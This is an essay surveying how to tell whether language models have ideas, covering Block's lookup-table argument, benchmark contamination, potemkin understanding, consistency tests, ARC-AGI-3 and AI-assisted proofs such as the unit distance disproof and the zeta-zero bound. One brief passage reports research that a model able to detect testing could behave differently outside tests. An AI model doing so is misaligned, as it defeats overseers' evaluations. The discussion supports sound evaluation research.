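*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without thinking. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. This set is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. The programmers keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

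If the judge asks how many pencils are in five boxes of 16, the machine answers 80. It also replies sensibly if the judge adds a box or disputes the answer, because the programmers have prepared for those cases too. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", since any cleverness in its replies came from the programmers. He compared it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of Jones's own skill at chess.

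Block also estimated the machine's size. English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms by common estimates. A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ possible conversations because the judge's 50 sentences can vary.

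So nobody could build the machine in this form, but Block's argument only requires it to be possible in principle. He argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If Block is right, two systems could give equally good answers in every possible test even though only one of them thinks.

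One objection is that the machine would fail a test of unpredictable length, because its programmers must know in advance how long the conversation will last. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The objector could answer that people with unlimited memory who never got tired could go on indefinitely, whereas the machine would still run out of replies. Block accepted this, but pointed out that it is a claim about the mechanism behind the answers, so the objector has conceded that answers aren't all that matters. The same reply works against anyone who adds to the definition of intelligence that a system must not need an impossibly large memory.

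Block's argument allows for machines that think. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though we owe much of it to our parents. The argument also doesn't show that chatbots work like the imaginary machine. A model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters has too few to store a separate reply to each of 10¹⁵ opening sentences, so it must produce most of its replies in some more general way.

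The argument is therefore a problem for interpretationists who say that the right pattern of behaviour is all there is to having beliefs. They must either accept that Block's machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. The argument is much less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who treat behaviour only as strong evidence of belief.

Block briefly mentions a smaller machine that raises a more realistic worry. It would combine a limited stock of prepared conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who misread questions and get bored. If a language model also mixes memorised answers, shortcuts and general principles, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, a test of its ideas has to show which of these produced the answer.

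### Answers in the training data

A correct answer proves little if the model saw the question and its answer during training. Researchers call this exposure contamination. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on, so they have to look for indirect signs of it.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. People did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests that they were easier, but models did worse on them. Models may have seen the 2024 problems in training, since those had been available for longer. The paper presents this only as a possibility, and the evidence is weak because what is easy for people is not always easy for models.

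A question's wording can also give away its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an AI system that seemed good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer the questions when researchers left out the diagrams, because certain words in the questions tended to go with certain answers.

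The obvious solution is to ask new questions, but it is hard to say what counts as new for a model trained on most of the available text. Even an unpublished problem may differ only slightly from a published one. Mitchell admits not knowing how to talk about applying knowledge to a new area when a model has been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics.

Researchers can instead change a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the bat-and-ball question, for example, they can make the bat cost $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball. If the total is still $1.10, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that answers 5 cents has answered the original question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a collection of easy questions published in November. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the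 well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

An exam includes only a few of the possible questions. This works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku should have 8 syllables instead of 7 will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions are enough to reveal it.

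Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this assumption precisely. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant example as valid or invalid, and write *f\** for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

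A person who gets these questions right must have understood the concept, but a model might misunderstand it in a way that no person would and still answer correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

To look for it, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

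| Task | Wrong answers | Wrong answers from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | About 28% | 50% |
| Write an example that meets certain requirements | 40% | Not applicable |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | Not applicable |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced words that did not rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

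These failures matter because the starting definition of an idea requires that its holder can use it in new settings, and a model that can only define a rhyme scheme does not meet that condition. Such failures may not be peculiar to models, since a student can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a real decision. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required the models to classify several examples correctly before counting them as passing the exam. This only modestly improved how well passing predicted their later answers. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples of the models' mistakes to show that people would do better on these tasks, and did not give the test to a comparison group of people.

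The researchers also had models write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But R1 got 39% of the writing tasks wrong, so its consistency did not mean it could use the concepts correctly. These models are now old, and newer ones may make far fewer such mistakes, but researchers would still need to check that an exam designed for people is valid for the newer models.

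### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also make accurate predictions without having learned the law that explains them. Newton's law says that the force between the sun and a planet is

F = GMm / r²

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned from the paths of planets and became very good at predicting them. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples that gave the force at each point of an orbit. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the way a model goes beyond them shows what it already assumes. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, it should have picked up the correct rule for forces easily.

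The model predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that fitted its predictions made no physical sense. The formula also changed with the task, so the model had not learned a consistent law, even a wrong one. The paper suggests something similar can happen with board games, where a model may track which moves are legal next rather than the board itself.

People can also predict things without knowing the underlying law. For centuries, astronomers predicted the movements of the planets using combinations of circles, and we still credit them with ideas about the planets, though not Newton's. Similarly, the experiment shows that accurate predictions of orbits are poor evidence that a model has Newton's idea. It leaves open whether a model trained on other material could acquire that idea.

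The difference between prediction and understanding matters most when circumstances change. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York. The model gave usable directions, but the map of Manhattan they reconstructed from its internal activity included nonexistent flyovers and nonexistent direct connections between streets. When the researchers introduced road closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. Testing it only on ordinary journeys would not have revealed the problem.

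Other models seem to learn more of the structure behind their training data. In another experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Charles Jin trained a model on short programs that control a simulated robot. The model eventually wrote correct programs for more than 90% of requests, and its internal activity appeared to track the robot's position and direction. So we can't assume either that a model has learned only shortcuts or that it has learned a law.

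### A test that may have been at fault

Like good answers, bad ones can mislead, as a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* shows. In that paper, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping the positions of coloured checkers, taking people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

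Shojaee and colleagues could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules. As the puzzles grew, accuracy eventually fell to zero or nearly zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Even giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

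Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were largely to blame. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list soon becomes very long:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
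| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The list for 13 disks would not have fitted within the limit. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, when they still had plenty of room. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". The score doesn't distinguish an answer that stops early from one that contains an illegal move, because both get zero.

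Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that *N* pairs can cross in a boat that holds *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The test therefore gave models zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. However, Shojaee and colleagues had found that most models began to fail with only three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. The impossible puzzles are a serious flaw in the test, but they don't explain the failures on smaller, solvable puzzles.

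Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Their programs were usually correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. This shows that a model can write a correct method without being able to carry it out over thousands of moves. If every token has a 99.99% chance of being right, an answer of 10,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of being error-free. People who understand the puzzle would probably also make a mistake somewhere in thousands of moves.

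However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program. Mitchell applies psychology's distinction between competence and performance to both sides of the dispute. Students who freeze in an exam may be competent but perform badly, and students who memorise a solution may perform well without being competent. Shojaee and colleagues may have mistaken poor performance for a lack of competence, and Lawsen may have mistaken good performance for competence. A fairer test would add an unfamiliar rule to the puzzle, then ask for both a program and a short list of moves.

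### Mitchell's proposals for better tests

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, which cannot explain how they do things. Mitchell set out six principles in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) and summarised them in an interview with Quanta Magazine:

- Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in anything that uses language fluently.
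- Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run control experiments.
- Vary the questions to see whether the ability carries over.
- Investigate how the system gets its results.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study the failures, and publish negative results.

None of this would surprise a psychologist, but Mitchell, as a computer scientist, was never offered a course in experimental methods. Mitchell also says AI researchers seldom repeat each other's studies.

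Mitchell also thinks that understanding has several dimensions. A chatbot can write a coherent story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. Deep understanding might mean doing well on many dimensions at once. If so, a single score is a poor measure of it, because very different combinations of strengths and weaknesses can produce the same average.

### Requiring the same success every time

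Most benchmarks count how many questions a model gets right, usually on one attempt. Kelly and colleagues tested whether models also succeed consistently. They used 136 groups of four questions, 544 in total, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a group test the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or clause order. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

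To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four randomly chosen attempts at each question in a group would all be right. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance for that question is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *c*. The chance is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The measure is strict, since one wrong answer in 24 attempts reduces a group's score to a third.

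| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If errors were independent, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, so the models' errors must be concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra shows this most clearly. Its score was almost the same whether it had to answer a question correctly once or four times, because it mostly failed the same few questions every time.

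Kelly and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary abilities but do not apply them reliably, because the models usually failed only one question in a group. That is plausible for many errors. But when a model always got a question wrong, some small change in the question must have required something the model could not do.

About 73% of the wrong answers also came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting partly overlapping objects, which is more a failure of sight than of thought. Such an error doesn't show that a concept is missing, since a person who miscounts mugs still understands what a number is. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

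The comparison with people is incomplete. Four people answered one question from each group without tools such as calculators and got 90.8% right. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row, and they might well do worse than the best models. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so the scores do not show how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks.

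The kinds of mistake people and models made are more revealing. Before the final selection, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did comparatively badly on counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, people tended to do better where models did worse (a correlation of −0.64). This supports Mancoridis and colleagues' warning that an exam designed around people's mistakes can miss those that models make.

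### Unfamiliar environments

Tests can also make remembered answers less useful by putting a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments. The player has to discover by experiment how each one works and what the goal is. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

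Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version of the test by November. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

This is better evidence of ideas than a high score on a written exam. A player without instructions has to guess a rule, act on it and give it up when the result contradicts it, which is close to what Popper and Deutsch mean by thinking. The rise also shows how quickly a conclusion drawn from failure can become outdated. Someone who concluded in March that language models could not explore a new environment would have been clearly wrong within eight months.

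The scores still leave some questions open. Developers had several months to train models on similar games, so this type of game may have become more familiar to the models even if each environment was new. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows that the score depends partly on the software around the model. To find out whether a model criticised its own guesses, researchers would have to check its sequence of moves to see whether each failure changed what it tried next.

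### Why tests of behaviour remain necessary

Although answers can mislead in many ways, Cherep and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to give up on testing behaviour and study only what happens inside models. Looking inside a system shows how it represents and processes information, but its behaviour also depends on its environment. They recommend changing that environment and watching what the system does, alongside research on its internal activity.

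In simulated robot walking, for example, a simple controller that follows a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors can compete with controllers that learned from rewards. When researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the learned controllers became much worse, while the simple one kept working. This difference didn't show up in the ordinary score, and it took a second behavioural test to find it.

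Interpretability also relies on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, knew that Claude's Texas features mattered because replacing them changed the model's answer. There would be little reason to call something an idea if it had no effect on what the model did.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if a model can detect when someone is testing it, a finite set of tests may not distinguish it from a model that behaves differently outside the tests. Cherep and colleagues warn that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent, as researchers on animal behaviour have often discovered.

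Mitchell tells a well-known story in Quanta Magazine about the opposite mistake, finding an ability that isn't there. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and many scientists believed that he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw small, unconscious signals in people's faces. Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions in which people asked the questions, without examining the horse's brain.

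## What AI discoveries show about whether models have ideas

A model may have seen the answer to a test question in training. That is much less likely with a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, so solving one is better evidence that the model can discover something. In 2026 AI systems solved several such problems, and computer checks or expert review confirmed the proofs. But a correct proof doesn't show how the system found it, how much came from earlier work or from the people running the system, or whether the system corrected its own mistakes.

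### Erdős's grid

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He used a square grid with carefully chosen spacing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* illustrates this with small numbers. If the spacing is 1, each point inside the grid has four others at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, each has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a point three steps across and four steps up is also at distance 1. If it is 1/√65, each has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

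The number 65 works well because of its prime factors, 5 and 13. Mathematicians can treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, some primes split into two factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the centre. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 points in total. With *t* different primes of this kind, the total is 4 × 2ᵗ, so each extra prime doubles it.

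Each extra prime also makes the circle bigger, and the grid needs many more points to contain it. For a constant *c*, Erdős's arrangement therefore gives only about

n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs. The exponent is above 1 but falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement, and for 80 years most experts agreed.

### Fixing the primes and varying the number field

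In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and published it with their own comments as *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). According to Arul Shankar, one of the nine, the main change was to keep the same primes and use larger and larger number systems, whereas Erdős had kept the same number system and used more and more primes.

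These systems, called number fields, extend the ordinary fractions with solutions to equations, such as i or √5. A field's degree measures the size of the extension. The prime 101 splits into one pair of factors among the Gaussian integers, (10 + i)(10 − i). In a suitable field of degree 2*f* it splits into *f* pairs, which gives 2ᶠ ways to choose one factor from each pair without using a larger prime. Technical conditions rule out some of the choices, but using each factor many times makes up for the loss.

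The numbers in such a field form a grid in a space of 2*f* dimensions, and the proof projects part of this grid onto the plane. A larger field requires more points, but the number of pairs grows faster. In the simplified proof there are constants A and B, with B greater than A, such that

number of points ≤ Aᶠ

2 × number of pairs ≥ Bᶠ

However large *f* becomes, the exponent therefore stays at about log B / log A or more, which is a fixed number above 1. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, another of the nine, has since proved an exponent of 1.014.

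### How mathematicians interpreted the result

Shankar calls the proof very human, though extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom puts more weight on patience and breadth of knowledge. The model met four conditions for finding this counterexample that few people met together. A mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth a long effort, and know enough about an advanced part of number theory to complete the proof.

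Sawin explains why even a well-prepared person might have given up. In any single number field, the obvious version of the method gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. The advantage appears only if the field keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of growing fields, but such constructions take a long time to work through and often fail.

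Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The tools already existed, but that is true of many human ideas, and someone still has to see that two tools belong together. Bloom's explanation is also compatible with Shankar's. Knowledge gave the model the tools, and patience kept it going, but tools can be combined in a great many ways, so either the model had some sense of which combinations were promising or it tried a huge number of them.

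Melanie Matchett Wood warns against judging from one success, because the public does not see all the incorrect proofs AI has produced. She also thinks the same nine experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one.

According to Understanding AI, a chart from OpenAI shows that the model solves this problem about half the time with its largest reasoning budget, so its success was not a rare accident. But people are discussing this problem because the model solved it, so that rate doesn't show how well AI does on open problems in general. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind agent tried 353 open Erdős problems that same spring and solved nine, or about 2.5%.

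### An edited record of the reasoning

Shankar also describes the model's written reasoning, most of which was about building a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. The model went through ideas from many areas of mathematics quite quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes some of these attempts. In one, the model takes *d* arrows of length 1, pointing in different directions, and marks the end point of every sum of some of them. This gives 2ᵈ points, each at distance 1 from *d* others, which is worse than Erdős's grid. The text then explains that independent directions need too many points, whereas the grid fits many directions into two dimensions. So the model tries to fit many arrows of length 1 into a few dimensions, using arrows to the corners of a regular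 polygon. These fail too. The model also tries the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which turn out to be Erdős's grid again.

Later the model considers that the best arrangements might involve number fields of enormous degree. At first this is an obstacle, because the model can't get a useful bound from such fields. Then it writes that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and turns to the approach that eventually worked.

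If this is what happened, the reasons earlier guesses failed shaped the later ones, as Popper thought they should. But OpenAI calls the document a rewritten summary, and Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning. An editor aiming for readability may connect two attempts that the model made for unrelated reasons, or leave out hundreds of aimless attempts. Unedited records of several runs, including failed ones, would be much stronger evidence.

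### Counting the hints

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wanted a way to compare the proofs that people and AI can find. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that an expert would need to rebuild it. Imagine a book that translates strings of 0s and 1s into hints, with short strings for common advice. An expert could do without a string of *k* digits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers adjusts the measure to

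2ᵏ + t

where *k* is the length of the shortest sufficient set of hints and *t* is the time the expert then needs to rebuild the proof. He tries this out on the unit distance problem with three hints:

| Hint | How long it would be |
|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | One digit, since the alternative is to look for a proof |
| Generalise the best known construction | Short, because this is such common advice |
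| Use number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded | Longer, though the earlier hints make it easier to express |

The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a lot but might not be enough to finish the proof.

Gowers adds that surprising hints should count for more than their length. He had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. By the usual measure of information, an expert who puts the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 16 gains four bits, not one, from being told in the first hint that the conjecture is false.

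If the three hints came to 4, 4 and 12 binary digits, an expert without them would face about a million possibilities (2²⁰), and another ten digits would make that a billion. Gowers gives no figure for the total, but he guesses that it is fairly small, and much smaller than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which relied on several surprising connections. He admits that this is speculation, but it fits a later finding, reported by Understanding AI, that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint.

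This measures the proof, not how someone found it, so a system that tried a million combinations would get the same score as one that quickly recognised the right one. Gowers asks whether AI searches through possible hints less efficiently than people. He saw no obvious sign of this in the written reasoning, but that evidence is weak if he saw only the edited version.

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he had expected a proof of the conjecture to require a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss afterwards as easier than expected.

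### Zeros of the zeta function

A result from August 2026 came with a much fuller record. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes one complex number and gives another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it gives 0, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line, a claim now called the Riemann hypothesis. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line.

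Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and this time one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 others for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians and two outside experts examined the proof of the new bound, and Claude and another employee wrote a version that a proof checker accepted.

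The proof depends on a way of counting. From the primes alone, the agents could build a table of numbers whose eigenvalues, certain numbers that characterise the table, are related to the zeros. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and a pair also accounts for at most one. This means that

zeros on the line ≥ 2 × positive eigenvalues − all zeros

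If there are 100 zeros and at least 75 positive eigenvalues, then at least 50 of the zeros lie on the line. The agents' first result was that at least half the zeros lie on the line. A further inequality raised this bound to two thirds, and a small refinement raised it to 67.2%.

In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". But he saw no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis with these methods. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove it, because a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere.

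### Who did the correcting

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* uses logs to trace the work. The 650 failed ideas contributed nothing to the proof, and the coordinator used their record only to avoid repeating them. Some failures in the second attempt were more useful. One agent tried to build a mathematical object and found that a quantity that had to be positive was often negative. About twelve hours later, the coordinator began treating the negative values as possibly informative and assigned a new agent, E2, to use the number of negative eigenvalues to limit how many zeros could be off the line.

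E2 calculated that number and kept getting zero, so the plan could not work. It then reversed the plan and used the positive eigenvalues to show that many zeros are on the line. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript of E2's three and a half hours of work, notes that E2's instructions had not suggested the reversal.

The coordinator told Sumner that its "prior is that it's wrong", and sent the argument to three referee agents. Each had orders to find an error and could not see the others' reports. Several corrections followed, by different agents:

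| What was wrong | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The plan to count negative eigenvalues | E2, which was carrying it out | Calculation |
| A false assumption in E2's written proof | Two referees, independently | Trying to refute the proof |
| The coordinator's advice on how to reach two thirds | The agent that received the advice | Numerical experiments |
| A claim in one referee's own instructions | That referee | Checking it term by term |

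One of the referees who found the false assumption suggested a repair, and a fourth referee worked it out in full. To test the argument, the first referee also invented hundreds of zeros off the line and found that the method never wrongly placed any of them on it.

So copies of one model did nearly all the correcting among themselves before any mathematician saw the proof. This arrangement may have helped because models reject a false claim more readily when it seems to come from someone else, as Chen and colleagues found. A referee reads the proof as another agent's work and has instructions to attack it, so its success doesn't show that E2 would have found the false assumption alone.

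The agents also relied on outside checks to correct themselves, testing their claims against known zeros and published theorems. On the criticism view, that is no objection if the model itself works out what a failure means, as E2 did. After a calculation showed that the negative eigenvalues were useless, E2 switched to the positive ones, though no calculation had shown that it should. E2 also rejected part of the task it had been given, which Deutsch thinks a person can do and ordinary AI software can't.

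Sumner's part is harder to assess. Anthropic says most of Sumner's messages were encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". But the coordinator did nothing with the puzzling negative values until Sumner asked for more ideas, and Sumner set the target of two thirds. If a thinker should follow up unforeseen problems unprompted, E2 meets that condition better than the coordinator. According to the first page of the resulting paper (Claude, 2026), the argument is Claude's, and Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation.

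A weakness of this history is that Claude wrote it. Anthropic says that no person wrote or edited the text, and the transcript of E2's work leaves out its thinking. In its favour, the history records mistakes that make the coordinator look worse, including crediting a repair to the wrong referee.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes reasoning by Claude agents that turned an existing proof of the theorem into one a computer could check. In one excerpt, an agent reads another's objection to its claim about certain fractions. It works through an example, agrees that the claim is false and gives up its planned proof, but notes that the theorem it wanted might still be true. In another excerpt, an agent nearly weakens a claim it is unsure of, but keeps it after finding an example that shows the claim was right. A model that merely gave in to doubt would have backed down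 both times. However, Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they can't show how often it reasons this well.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had studied the August result, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". He published the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without a written paper, and said it took up more than 250,000 pages.

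A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had confirmed:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independently written proof checkers accept every step.

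Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the result it was supposed to prove.

A checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function also has zeros at negative even numbers such as −2, −4 and −6, which the hypothesis does not cover. A statement that didn't exclude them would be false, and one that excluded too much might be easy to prove. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that experts had already reviewed the version in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not adjust it to suit the proof. The release also covers related functions, using its own definitions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these definitions clause by clause and finds that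 writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" in certain places would have included zeros that make the statement false.

The certificate also doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof. On November 22, KIberblick reported that nobody did yet. Quanta Magazine describes a similar case, another of Alpöge's proofs from 2026. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that a formal version had made people confident of the result, but that they had only begun to digest Alpöge's own proof and to see how the formal one relates to it. When a written proof and a formal one differ, the checker verifies only the formal one.

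We can't infer much from the proof's length. The Fermat project that Anthropic describes produced about 13 million lines of Lean, although it followed an argument that mathematicians already understood. A very long formal proof may therefore contain ideas that people could explain much more briefly.

The division of work between Alpöge and Claude is less clear than in the August case, since "working with Claude" could describe many arrangements. Sumner could not have supplied the crucial mathematics, but Alpöge is an expert in number theory, and a single remark from him might have been worth many of Gowers's digits. Although Gowers did not propose this use of his measure, other experts with a full record of the messages could use it to judge how much of the proof Alpöge's guidance had already determined and how much Claude had to find.

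### Where an idea came from

Even when no person guides a model, its training data may contain much of what it appears to discover. Wood complains that OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem did not cite closely related earlier work. If a person had written the paper, mathematicians would assume the author did not know of that work and had thought of the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that has, in some sense, read everything.

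A supposed discovery may also turn out to be old. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto, a student, announced on Christmas Day in 2025 that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. He believed it was the first time a model had done this alone. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The model may have found the solution independently or drawn on that paper, and no one could tell which from the proof alone.

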